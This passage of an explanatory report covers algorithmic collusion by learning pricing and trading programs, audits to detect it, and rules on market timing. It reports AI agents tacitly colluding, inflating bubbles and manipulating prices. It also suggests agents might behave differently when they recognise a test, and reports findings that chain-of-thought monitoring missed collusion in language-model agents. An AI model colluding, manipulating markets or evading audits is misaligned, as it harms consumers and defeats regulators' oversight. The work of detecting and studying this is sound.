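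Holding back also makes the price less informative, leaving it 6 dollars from the true value instead of 4. The people on the other side sell fewer units but lose more on each, so their total loss rises from 3,200 dollars to 3,600. Most of that loss would occur even if the informed traders competed.

### A simulated market with four kinds of trader

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced two such informed traders with Q-learning programs. The other participants are noise traders, a market maker and "information-insensitive investors", who buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above, whatever the latest news. These investors could be pension funds hedging a risk, or private investors who trade on price charts.

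Each round has a new asset, which the researchers compare to an option about to expire. The programs are given its exact payoff, along with the previous round's price and value, and each picks one of 15 order sizes. The market maker uses the last 10,000 rounds to estimate how to set its price, balancing the cost of holding the asset against the risk of pricing it wrongly.

With 10 possible values and 31 price bands, each program's table has 46,500 cells. The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second, that would be between eight months and almost 1,600 years.

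When there was little noise trading, the collusion index averaged about 0.75, but the programs earned only about 10 per cent more than under competition, because even a perfect cartel gains little in these conditions. In the example above, such a cartel earns 1,800 instead of 1,600, or 12.5 per cent more.

### Punishment when the price is a clear signal

The programs cannot see each other's orders, but they can compare the last price with the last value. If an asset worth 112 traded at 106, both programs probably held back, but if it traded at 108, at least one probably traded aggressively. A trader following a price-trigger strategy uses this comparison to decide how to trade, holding back as long as prices react moderately to news and trading aggressively for a while after a strong reaction.

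To see whether the programs had learned such a strategy, Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade too much for a single round. That program gained and the other lost. In the next round both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. This punishment continued, but more weakly, in the round after that.

An unexpected order from noise traders provoked the same reaction, although neither program was at fault. The programs did not react to a shock equal to 0.25 per cent of an informed trader's average order, but they reacted about equally strongly to shocks of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent, as a trigger strategy would. Sorting prices into 31 bands may partly explain this, because a program cannot detect a price change within a band.

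The most convincing test removed the last price from what the programs could see. The collusion index fell to zero.

As with den Boer and colleagues' shoe sellers, the punishment is left over from an early competitive phase. Both programs start by trading aggressively, and their profit estimates for large orders fall as competition reduces profits. Their estimates for small orders after a moderate price reaction hardly change, because they rarely try them. Eventually the estimates for large orders in that situation fall below those for small ones, so both programs place small orders. The price then reacts moderately again, which reinforces the pattern. After a strong price reaction, the programs still estimate that aggressive trading is the most profitable choice.

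This works only if the clue is reliable. Dou and colleagues prove that price-trigger collusion is impossible if there is too much noise trading, which agrees with the earlier result that hidden price cuts make collusion hard to sustain. This kind of collusion is also impossible if there are too few information-insensitive investors, because the market maker then concentrates on working out what the informed traders know. The informed traders must therefore trade cautiously even when they compete, and noise dominates the price.

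Judging by the simulation's settings, price triggers prevailed among the programs only when a typical noise order was less than about 3 per cent of the size of a typical informed order. Markets with so little noise trading are probably rare.

### Caution learned from bad luck

With much more noise, the programs earned high profits again, this time because both had learned to trade too cautiously. When the researchers forced one program to trade too much, the other did not react.

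Suppose trader 2 in the example buys 300 units. Trader 1 then earns an average of 2,000 by buying 400 units and 1,800 by buying 300, and the estimates in its table match these averages. One day noise traders buy 1,000 units, which raises the price by 10 dollars, and trader 1 loses 2,000 on its order of 400. If its learning rate is 0.1 and it ignores future profits, its estimate for that order falls to 1,600, so it switches to 300. It will return to 400 only if bad luck also lowers its estimate for 300 below 1,600, which is less likely because profits vary less on the smaller order.

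Good luck doesn't have the same lasting effect. If noise traders had sold 1,000 units instead, the estimate for 400 would have risen to 2,400. The program would have kept buying 400, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down. An estimate that is too low persists because the program stops collecting the data that would correct it. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, and describe the two mechanisms as collusion through "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

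The programs' settings help to tell the two apart. In the low-noise market, programs that valued future profits more (a higher discount factor) colluded more. In the high-noise market, the discount factor hardly mattered, as expected if no threat of future punishment is involved. The learning rate mattered there instead. A program with a low learning rate averages over more rounds, so one bad round affects its estimates less.

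| Learning rate, trader 1 | Learning rate, trader 2 | Collusion index, trader 1 | Collusion index, trader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A firm that lowers its program's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 earns more, whichever of the two rates its rival uses, but if both firms do so, most of the extra profit disappears. Dou and colleagues argue that programs will avoid undercutting each other this way, because programs allowed to learn their own learning rates settled together on high ones. Trading firms may be less restrained, since they employ people to find better models and would have every reason to use one they found. Over-pruning therefore seems the more likely of the two mechanisms to fade as software improves.

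The evidence is less clear between the two extremes. The March 2025 version of the study reports some collusion at every level of noise, with the least at intermediate levels. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's Forum on Central Banking, summarises the same work as finding no collusion at those levels.

The word "collusion" has also drawn objections. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection is fair as a point about ordinary language, but the low-noise result is tacit collusion in the economist's sense. The high-noise result is still exploitative, though it isn't tacit collusion in that sense, and Dou and colleagues accept that it may not meet Calvano and colleagues' definition of collusion either.

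### Who loses

Which traders lose depends on the amount of noise. These are average results per round in markets with many information-insensitive investors. The market maker roughly broke even in every one of these markets.

| Typical noise order, compared with a typical informed order | Each informed program | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousandth | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
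| Almost as large | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| More than twice as large | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

In the first row, the informed programs would have earned about 98 in total if they had competed, so collusion accounts for only about 10 of the 108 that the other investors lost. In the last row, those investors make money because noise traders push prices so far from the usual value that betting that they will return to it is profitable.

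Collusion also harms people who are not on the other side of a particular trade. Under both mechanisms, when the programs made higher profits, prices were less informative, pricing errors were larger and liquidity was lower, so the market absorbed other people's orders less easily. When there was little noise, adding informed traders weakened the effect once there were at least four.

### Inflating a price together

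The traders described so far keep prices too close to their usual level. A follow-up study by the same researchers, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), examines whether programs can also push a price too far and profit from the reversal. The market it describes has informed speculators; positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen; and arbitrageurs, who bet against wrong prices but have limited means to do so.

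In a small example, the asset is worth 100 dollars, and every 100 units bought still raise the price by one dollar. Two speculators buy 300 units each at 106 dollars per unit. Feedback investors notice the rise and buy 900 units, which takes the price to 115. If the speculators then sell together, they receive 109 dollars per unit and earn 900 dollars each. The feedback investors are left with 900 units they overpaid for.

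The scheme works only if the followers buy more than the speculators did. If the followers had bought 300 units, the speculators would have had to sell at 103, for less than they paid.

Dou identifies two reasons why such a plan is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. First, once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the other. In the example, the one who sells first sells at 112 and earns 1,800. If the fall in price then leads feedback investors to sell 450 units, the second speculator sells at 104.50 and loses 450. Second, a speculator who doesn't join at the start is hard to punish, because without a large bubble there is little profit to take away.

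The programs in this study are more capable than ordinary Q-learners because they have a planning module that lets them anticipate how today's orders affect tomorrow's market. According to Dou, they overcame both obstacles without communicating, by using several price triggers in combination. When feedback trading was strong, they learned to amplify real changes in value and then unwind their positions together. Goldstein reports that ordinary Q-learners did not behave this way. These programs destabilised the price because doing so was profitable, unlike the programs in the 2010 flash crash, which followed separate rules and pushed a price down by accident.

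The idea that informed speculators may feed a bubble instead of fighting it is much older than learning software. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) traces the idea to De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, and derives a similar result for learning programs that trade on an automated exchange.

Algorithms may not need to coordinate to manipulate a market. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) puts a single learning program among private investors who follow the herd. The program discovered a repeating cycle of manipulation that nobody had written into it. The cycle depends on orders moving prices in proportion to the square root of their size, so it is risky to generalise from any one simulated market, including the one in which Dou's programs learned to create bubbles. But the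 result also means that a regulator who looks only for coordination between firms could miss manipulation by one of them.

### Market makers and the spread

Market makers can exploit other traders more directly by keeping the spread wide. How hard they compete depends partly on the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change.

Suppose two dealers sell an asset that costs them 100 dollars, and customers go to the cheaper dealer or split evenly if the prices are equal. If the tick is 5 cents and both charge 100.10, each earns 10 cents on half the sales. A dealer that undercut to 100.05 would earn 5 cents on every sale, which is the same profit. With a tick of 1 cent, it could charge 100.09 and earn 9 cents on every sale, and undercutting would raise its profit at any shared price above 100.02. With three dealers, each would have only a third of the sales at 100.10, so undercutting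 would raise a dealer's profit even with the 5-cent tick.

A wide spread can therefore be the competitive outcome when ticks are coarse and dealers are few, and an investigator should consider this before blaming the software. A finer tick also gives learning programs more prices to try. In the shoe market, the collusion index fell when Calvano and colleagues gave their programs more possible prices or more rivals. Dealers' programs may react the same way, although dealers also face customers who know more than they do.

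The effect of memory depends on what dealers can see. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, as summarised by Dou and colleagues, study Q-learning market makers that have no memory. Such programs cannot punish each other, so if they keep spreads too wide, the cause must be a learning error such as spontaneous coupling. Programs that remember rivals' quotes, which are public on many exchanges, could also learn to retaliate. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) links memory to high profits in a related task, trading a large block of an asset without moving its price too much.

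Dealer algorithms that learn sometimes compete fiercely. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) pits dealers with different goals against each other. A program designed to minimise its opponent's profit took much of the business from one that only maximised its own, and average spreads narrowed. This shows that the goal a firm sets can matter as much as the learning method. It is weaker evidence about whether collusion is likely, because a firm that wants to make money has little reason to make minimising a rival's profit its goal.

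### From simulated markets to real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. Goldstein explains that researchers cannot test the results on market data because they do not know which traders use which algorithms. He argues that simulations are still credible because a program, unlike a person in a laboratory, does not know it is in an experiment.

A trading program may behave the same way in a simulation and a real market, but the two settings differ. In Dou and colleagues' collusion study, both firms know the asset's exact value, which becomes public after every round, and the main experiments give them the same algorithm. Real traders disagree about what an asset is worth and may wait months to find out who was right. Dou and colleagues also note that trading programs in use today may not rely exclusively on Q-learning.

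Some field evidence fits their account of who loses. A 2024 study they cite, by Chen, Peng and Zhou, suggests that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from private investors who trade on price charts, and that those investors can make money when markets are very noisy. This is not evidence of coordination, because a single well-informed program could exploit chart traders just as well.

Financial authorities have mostly issued warnings. According to Dou and colleagues, the SEC has warned that trading algorithms might learn to collude, and Gary Gensler, then its chair, said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. The SEC has also approved an order type for the Nasdaq exchange that uses reinforcement learning. Regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent, and Goldstein suggests in his 2026 paper that this approach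 may need to change when the traders are algorithms. To change it, regulators would first need to know which firms' algorithms learn and what information those algorithms receive.

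## How coordination can be tested for

A high price alone doesn't show that sellers are colluding. If both shoe sellers charge 1.925, they may be colluding, or they may be competing with higher costs than an outsider assumes. They may also have a unit cost of 1 and be competing for buyers who see the brands as very different (a μ of 0.60 instead of 0.25), which also gives a competitive price of 1.925. Economists call this an identification problem, because the same data fit several explanations.

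Parallel prices are also hard to interpret. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give the example of hotels in a business district, which all charge more during the week because they all know that demand is higher then. They argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid such correlation. Programs that learn independently can also reach high prices through similar errors, without retaliating against each other. Investigators therefore need one test for whether prices are above the competitive level and another for whether the threat of retaliation keeps them there.

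### What an auditor can see

Anyone can collect public prices and search them for odd patterns, as Assad and colleagues did when they looked for abrupt changes in how petrol stations set prices. The CMA said in March 2026 that it was screening for algorithmic collusion with tools that include machine learning and AI agents. It uses the results to supplement legal and economic analysis.

That caution is justified because most flags can be false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose one market in a hundred is collusive, and a screen flags 90 per cent of collusive markets and 5 per cent of competitive ones. Out of 1,000 markets, it flags 9 collusive ones and about 50 competitive ones, so about five flags in six are false alarms. The CMA's description of its screening gives no error rates.

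Time-stamped logs from a seller also show its sales and the exact order of price changes. If the seller's program picks prices at random, the logs can include the probability of each price. An auditor can then estimate what the seller would have earned at other prices, and look for accidental price cuts to see how rivals responded.

An auditor can read a program's code to find what it is designed to maximise, which data it uses and any fixed rules. A rule that matches every price cut within a minute is easy to find. A Q-learning program's code contains only the method for updating its table, so the auditor also needs the table to see the program's strategy. If the program uses a neural network instead of a table, the auditor can learn little about how it will behave by inspecting the network, even with a complete copy.

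An auditor with a running copy of a pricing algorithm can test how it responds to a price cut, even if no cut occurs in the market because prices stay high and steady. Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that regulators examine code and run programs on simulated inputs, looking for properties the law could prohibit. Hartline and colleagues object that code review needs expensive experts and could expose trade secrets, and that simulated inputs cover only a tiny part of what a program may encounter. They propose an audit that needs only the seller's records.

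### An audit based on regret

The audit rests on the idea that a seller is not colluding if it charges roughly the most profitable price given what its rivals charge. Calibrated regret, also known as swap regret, measures how far a seller falls short of this:

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) · Σ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) · xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) · xₜ(pₜ) ]

Here c is the seller's unit cost, pₜ is its price in round t, and T is the number of rounds. The function xₜ(p) is how much the seller would have sold in that round at price p, with its rivals' prices unchanged. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example every 1.925 with 1.662, and the maximum comes from the most profitable set of replacements. If the seller draws its prices at random, the audit averages over the prices it could have drawn, weighted by their probabilities.

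Regret against the best single price is a simpler measure, but a colluding seller can pass a test based on it. In an example by Hartline and colleagues, a seller can recognise shoppers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would earn more than this mixture, so the seller has no regret by the simpler measure. But it would earn more by lowering the 0.66 price to 0.60 and keeping the 0.30 price, and calibrated regret includes that gain.

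Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that the simpler measure can fail even if no seller has private information and demand is stable. In their example, one seller steers a learning rival so that both charge above the competitive price in a constant fraction of rounds. Both earn more than they would under competition, yet neither would have earned more by charging any single price throughout.

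To calculate calibrated regret, the auditor must estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge, using the seller's own random experiments. If the seller charges 1.662 with a probability of 5 per cent, the auditor multiplies sales in those rounds by 20 and counts zero in all the others. The average is correct in the long run, but it fluctuates a lot when the seller rarely charges that price.

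Suppose a shoe seller uses three prices while its rival always charges 1.925:

| Price | Share of rounds | Sales per shopper | Profit if unit cost is 1 | Profit if unit cost is 1.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 5% | 0.778 | 0.368 | 0.142 |
| 1.662 | 5% | 0.622 | 0.412 | 0.231 |
| 1.925 | 90% | 0.365 | 0.338 | 0.232 |

If the seller's cost is 1, it should have charged 1.662 whenever it charged either of the other two prices. It would have gained 0.074 in 90 per cent of rounds and 0.044 in 5 per cent, so its regret is about 0.069. If its cost is 1.29, 1.925 is the best of the three prices, and its only regret is the profit lost in its experiments, about 0.004.

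The auditor usually knows only a plausible range for the seller's cost, and uses the cost in that range that gives the lowest regret. The auditor then adds a margin for sampling error and passes the seller if the total is at most 2r, where r is the regret the regulator tolerates. Suppose r is 0.01. If the cost range is 1 to 1.1, the lowest regret is 0.047 and the seller fails. If the range is 1 to 1.3, the lowest regret is 0.004, and the seller passes with enough data.

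### How much data the audit needs

Hartline and colleagues prove that the following number of rounds is enough:

T = 2 · ln(2k²/f) · (k · P/r)² · (1/m + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, m is the lowest probability with which the seller charges any of them, and f is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. With that much data, a seller whose regret is at most r passes with probability 1 − f, and a seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with the same probability.

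For the three prices in the example and an f of 5 per cent, T is about 1.7 billion rounds. If each of the shoe seller's 100 daily shoppers counts as a round, that takes 47,000 years. A marketplace with a million shoppers a day would need almost five years.

Such formulas often overstate how much data a test needs in practice, but this audit's margin for error includes the same caution. In the example, the margin alone exceeds 2r until the auditor has about 430 million rounds, so every seller fails before then, including a perfectly competitive one. In their 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the audit suits online markets with very frequent transactions, and they leave reducing the data requirement as an open problem.

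More experimentation reduces the data needed but costs the seller money. The 2024 paper shows how to add random prices to an existing program so that its records can be audited. If each of 15 possible prices must be charged with a probability of at least 1 per cent, the program has to pick at random in 15 per cent of rounds. Even then, the formula requires 1.6 trillion rounds.

The 2024 audit also requires every possible price to have some chance of being charged in every round. A shop that charges 2.99 but never 3.00 would fail this requirement for no good reason. The 2025 version relaxes it by assuming that each unused price would have sold as much as it possibly could. Since a higher price never sells more, 3.00 would sell at most as much as 2.99, so the shop has missed out on at most one cent per sale. If the seller has tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that everyone would have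 bought.

The refinement doesn't help a seller whose price never changes. A shoe seller that always charges the competitive price of 1.473 sells to 47 per cent of shoppers. The auditor must assume that it could have sold just as much at 1.662, for a profit of 0.312 instead of 0.223, so the seller fails. If a program varies its prices but doesn't record its probabilities, the auditor can estimate them from the prices it charged over a period, provided the probabilities changed slowly.

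### What passing the audit means

If a seller passes the test, its prices were close to its most profitable response for at least one plausible cost. If all sellers pass at their true costs, their prices are close to a correlated equilibrium, which generalises the one-shot Nash equilibrium by allowing sellers to react to shared information such as the day of the week.

The audit can miss sellers whose prices would be competitive if their costs were higher. Hartline and colleagues ran two Q-learning programs without memory for a million rounds. With unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, the programs usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, rather than the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The lower-cost seller's estimated regret was 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. It would therefore pass an audit with a threshold of 0.006 if the auditor considered a cost of 0.3 plausible.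 This comparison leaves out the margin for error, which after a million rounds would have been thousands of times the threshold. A regulator could narrow the range of plausible costs by investigating the market or by requiring suppliers of pricing software to record the costs that clients enter.

A pass also applies only to the period the records cover. If a seller flips a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive program and happens to run the competitive one, the seller passes. Hartline and colleagues accept this, because no one can tell from sales data what an unused program would have done.

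Failing the audit doesn't prove tacit collusion. A seller may fail because it kept its price high to avoid retaliation, but also because its pricing program is poor or it experimented too little. Hartline and colleagues argue that regulators can still hold sellers to this standard because algorithms that meet it are readily available. The audit therefore covers spontaneous coupling as well as reward-punishment schemes. It also catches a seller that uses random prices to keep a no-regret rival's price high, while the rival passes.

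When sellers change prices at different speeds, the audit's result depends on how long a round lasts. Suppose a fast seller charges 1.85 and has pushed its slow rival up to 2.05. If a round is long enough to include the fast seller's response to price changes, the auditor can see from the slow seller's records that undercutting would not raise its profit, so the slow seller can pass. The fast seller fails because it could earn more in any one round by charging about 1.70. But if a round ends before the fast seller responds, undercutting looks profitable for the slow seller too, so it also fails, even though it is being coerced.

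### Forcing a price cut on a copy

An auditor can test whether real programs retaliate by copying them after prices have settled and repeating Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut on the copies. Conjeaud and colleagues developed a way to detect punishment automatically.

Researchers trained pairs of Q-learning programs, turned off exploration, and then forced several price cuts, each to a randomly chosen lower price. After each cut, they recorded both programs' next 30 price updates. They did the same with programs that had updated their tables only once, so their responses depended almost entirely on random starting values.

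Two programs can punish in the same way but at different speeds, so the researchers compared the responses with dynamic time warping, which can stretch parts of one price path to match another. Suppose one program's prices after a cut are 1.78, 1.54, 1.78 and 1.78, and another's are 1.78, 1.54, 1.54 and 1.78. A round-by-round comparison gives a gap of 0.24 in the third round. Dynamic time warping matches the first program's single low price to both of the second program's low prices, so the distance between the paths is zero.

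A clustering method called DBSCAN then groups responses that have enough close neighbours and treats the rest as noise. It uses no information about which programs were trained or how many groups to expect. The researchers score the result with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the groups separate trained from untrained programs perfectly and around 0 if they match no better than chance. When both programs always updated together and had access to their rival's average price, the average distance was about 13 between two trained responses and 22 between a trained and an untrained one.

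A high score shows that the programs learned similar responses, but not that those responses are collusive. Well-trained competitive programs would also respond alike, so the comparison should include them and not just untrained programs. The auditor should also force price rises and price cuts of different sizes. Epivent and Lambin's programs punished rises as well as cuts, and an ordinary competitor's response depends on the size of the cut.

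The auditor also needs to test a program against the right opponent. Calvano and colleagues' programs at first coordinated poorly with programs from other sessions, so an auditor who tests one firm's program against a standard opponent could miss collusion that exists in the market. It is safer to copy all the competing programs at the same moment, with everything they have learned.

Programs may also behave differently under test. Hartline and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that undesirable behaviour can be hidden from testers. Language-model agents might do something similar without their owners' help if they recognise that a situation is artificial.

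### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language-model agents can write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they choose a price. An auditor could read this text for plans to keep prices high. This seems a simpler test, but it works only if the text reflects what drives the agent's decisions and the auditor can recognise collusion in it.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in the shoe sellers' market over 300 rounds. Every agent in a market used the same model. Eight of the models also competed in markets with three sellers. The researchers measured two kinds of faithfulness.

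Structural faithfulness is how well the influences an agent describes match those visible in the data. For two sellers, the researchers used another language model to extract claims such as "my rival's price affects my profit" from the agents' text. They then used statistical tests to look for the same links in the data, for example by checking whether one seller's past prices helped predict the other's. The score rises when the same links appear in the text and the data and point in the same direction. For three sellers, the researchers used a simpler measure, which compares the rivals an agent mentions with the rivals whose past prices help predict its own.

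Intent faithfulness is how well the agent's stated attitude matches its prices. The researchers labelled each round's text competitive, cooperative or neutral by its wording. A price counted as competitive if it was clearly below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was clearly above, and neutral otherwise. They compared how often each label occurred in the text and in the prices, using a divergence measure that runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no overlap. If an agent always wrote cooperatively but priced cooperatively in half the rounds and neutrally in the rest, the divergence would be 0.31.

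The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Collusion index, three sellers | Structural match, three sellers | Structural score, two sellers | Intent divergence, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.57 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

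The table leaves out the collusion indices for the two-seller market because the study's benchmark profits for that market, 0.183 and 0.316, don't match the values from its demand formula, 0.223 and 0.338.

GPT-5 described the influences on its prices most accurately and still earned more than the competitive profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model, and its stated intentions closely matched its prices. Collusive models' explanations were not significantly less faithful than those of the other models, so an auditor who looked only for misleading explanations would have had little reason to suspect them.

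Both measures have weaknesses. In a typical game with three sellers, the Claude Sonnet agents settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. Prices that hardly move give a statistical test little to detect, so the model's low structural scores may reflect stable prices rather than misleading text. The intent measure counts two agents that charge 1.925 in every round as neutral, even though that is the monopoly price. It would also label an agent competitive for charging slightly less than a rival that kept its price high.

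Lee and Park conclude that monitoring written reasoning cannot be the only safeguard. Their evidence supports this, but not their subtitle's stronger claim that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion", because they did not give the texts to a monitor and count how many collusive agents it caught. They also acknowledge that the Claude agents' reasoning could have revealed their coordination to a regulator.

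A keyword search of pricing agents' plans would probably miss a lot of coordination, since Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents rarely mentioned price wars in theirs. The CMA suggests that firms using language models for pricing also stress-test the wording of their prompts, which could show how much a small change in instructions affects prices.

### Which tests can work in time

The methods fail in different ways, so an auditor can use one to check another.

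| Method | Access needed | Likely false alarms | Likely missed cases | Main cost | When it can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening public prices | Public prices | Shared changes in cost or demand | Steady high prices that look normal | Following up false alarms | While prices are high, or later |
| Regret audit | Prices, sales, probabilities of each price and a cost range | Poor pricing programs and sellers that rarely experiment | Collusion that looks like high costs | Huge amounts of data and random prices | After enough rounds |
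| Code review | Source code and learned tables or networks | Harmless rules that react to rivals | Strategies learned later | Expert time | Before use |
| Forced price cuts | Working copies of all competing programs | Programs that return to familiar prices after any change | Situations outside the test and programs that recognise it | Rebuilding the market | Before use or at intervals |
| Reading reasoning | The agents' written reasoning | Talk of price wars that doesn't affect prices | Collusion the text doesn't mention | Little, if software reads the text | Before or soon after each price change |

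When a high price lasts for months, even a late finding can be useful. Investigators can use screening to pick out a market, check logs to see whether rivals respond to price cuts, and then test copies of the algorithms to help establish why. In fast trading, however, a scheme may be over before an auditor has requested the records.

Tests before use can prevent harm, but they are a poor guide to what a program will learn later. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators could require programs to keep passing the regret audit while in use, although they leave open how to run the audit continuously without fixing the number of rounds in advance.

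Software can also enforce a standard while prices are being set. Hartline and colleagues describe a proposal by Chassang and Ortner under which each seller would attach a "pricing wrapper" to its pricing program. The wrapper would monitor the program and make sure that the two together met a no-regret standard. It could act as fast as the pricing program. But if the standard only compared the seller's profit with what a single fixed price would have earned, a rival could still steer the seller towards prices above the competitive level.

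## Market rules that limit speed, timing and information

Exchanges, governments and online marketplaces set rules on when traders can act and what they can see. These rules can change how pricing programs behave without anyone having to prove collusion, but they also bind sellers who don't collude, and some have backfired.

### Pauses, delays and batches

A circuit breaker automatically halts trading after a large price move. Such halts, like the five-second one in the 2010 flash crash, interrupt a spiral in which programs keep reacting to each other's sales. They don't stop dealers from keeping their spreads steadily wide, because this causes no sudden price move to trigger the breaker.

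Halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, which made it harder to work out what funds holding the paused shares were worth. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed them twice in four days, and the authorities suspended it. Traders who expect a closure have a reason to sell before it comes, and their selling pushes prices closer to the level that triggers it.

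A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to orders. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. During that time it updates certain waiting orders whose prices follow the wider market, so fast traders can't trade against them at an outdated price. The fastest trader still comes first if a delay applies equally to everyone, so some exchanges delay only traders who accept existing offers, which gives dealers time to withdraw theirs. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf studied such a delay on the Canadian exchange Alpha and found that it helped fast dealers there but made trading conditions worse in the market as a whole.

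Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose a larger change. Suppose a dealer is offering to sell an asset at 100.05 dollars when public news raises its value to 100.10. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while nine equally fast firms try to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the cancellation comes first only one time in ten, and otherwise the dealer loses 5 cents a unit. To cover such losses, the dealer has to charge every customer a wider spread.

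In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 0.1 seconds, and then executes them together at a single price. A firm that is 0.0001 seconds faster than the dealer benefits only if the news arrives in the last 0.0001 seconds of the interval, which happens one time in a thousand. Even then, the nine firms have to outbid each other for the dealer's units, which pushes the price towards 100.10.

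Budish and colleagues' evidence comes from price gaps between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each one hardly changed. In a 2022 study of the London Stock Exchange, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that races to exploit such gaps account for about a fifth of trading volume and that eliminating them would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent. Customers would get that saving only if competition made dealers pass it on.

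### Petrol prices once a day

Governments have also limited how often petrol stations can change their prices.

| Place | Price rises | Price cuts | Published prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia (FuelWatch), since 2001 | Once a day | Once a day, at the same time | All stations |
| Austria, since 2011 | Once a day, at noon | At any time | The cheaper half of stations |
| Germany, since April 2026 | Once a day, at noon | At any time | All stations |

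All three rules aim to make prices easier for drivers to compare, but they affect a seller's reward for undercutting in opposite ways. Under FuelWatch, a rival cannot respond until the next day. If the shoe sellers followed the same rule, the one that undercut the monopoly price would gain 742 dollars, compared with 50 cents if its rival could respond within a minute. A patient seller still would not undercut, because a day or so at the competitive price would cancel the gain.

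The Austrian and German rules let sellers respond to a price cut instantly but delay the return to a high price. Suppose one shoe seller cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.662 at one in the afternoon and the other matches it within a minute. The first seller gains 50 cents. Both are then stuck at 1.662 or less until noon the next day, which costs each of them about 425 dollars. Without the rule, they could return to 1.925 within minutes. Such rules may therefore deter price cuts.

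The Australian competition authority and academic researchers have long disagreed about FuelWatch. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, the academic consensus is that the evidence points to higher prices and tacit collusion. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) traces how large petrol retailers in Perth used price leadership and experiments over about three years to establish a common pattern of price changes, after which margins rose. The retailers did not need learning software to do this. The transition began years after FuelWatch did, so daily pricing alone was not enough to produce collusion.

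The evidence from Austria is mixed. Its economy minister has extended the noon rule to the end of 2028 and partly credits it with keeping Austrian fuel cheaper than the eurozone average, according to VOL.AT's *Austria Extends Fuel Price Regulation Until 2028*. That comparison is weak because taxes and costs also differ between countries. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies that found no clear effect on average prices. From 16 March to 12 April 2026, Austria went further and allowed price rises on only three days a week, according to Statement's *Austria Lifts Temporary Restrictions on Fuel Prices* (2026).

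Germany's rule took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the Bundesregierung's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. Jung and colleagues compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after that date. Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre, with slightly larger increases at small and independent brands than at the big chains. The estimated rise for diesel was 2 to 3 cents, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

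The rule took effect at all German stations on the same day, so the researchers had no unaffected stations for comparison. Oil prices were also moving sharply because of the Iran war, and Easter fell within the first week. Margins can widen for a while after wholesale prices fall, with or without such a rule. Jung and colleagues call their results preliminary.

The average margin also differs from what drivers pay, because they can choose when to fill up. Before the reform, prices rose and fell seven or eight times a day. Now they jump at noon and fall until the next morning, with the lowest prices between about 7 a.m. and noon. A commuter who can wait until morning may gain, while someone on a long journey may have to pay the midday price.

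Later reports also suggest that prices change less often but are no lower. Justus Haucap, one of Jung's co-authors, says in dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) that stations now change prices eight times a day on average, down from 22. The motoring club ADAC found a gap of 17 cents between the day's highest and lowest diesel prices in September, wider than before the reform. The government's first evaluation, reported in Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, found steadier prices over the day but probably no savings.

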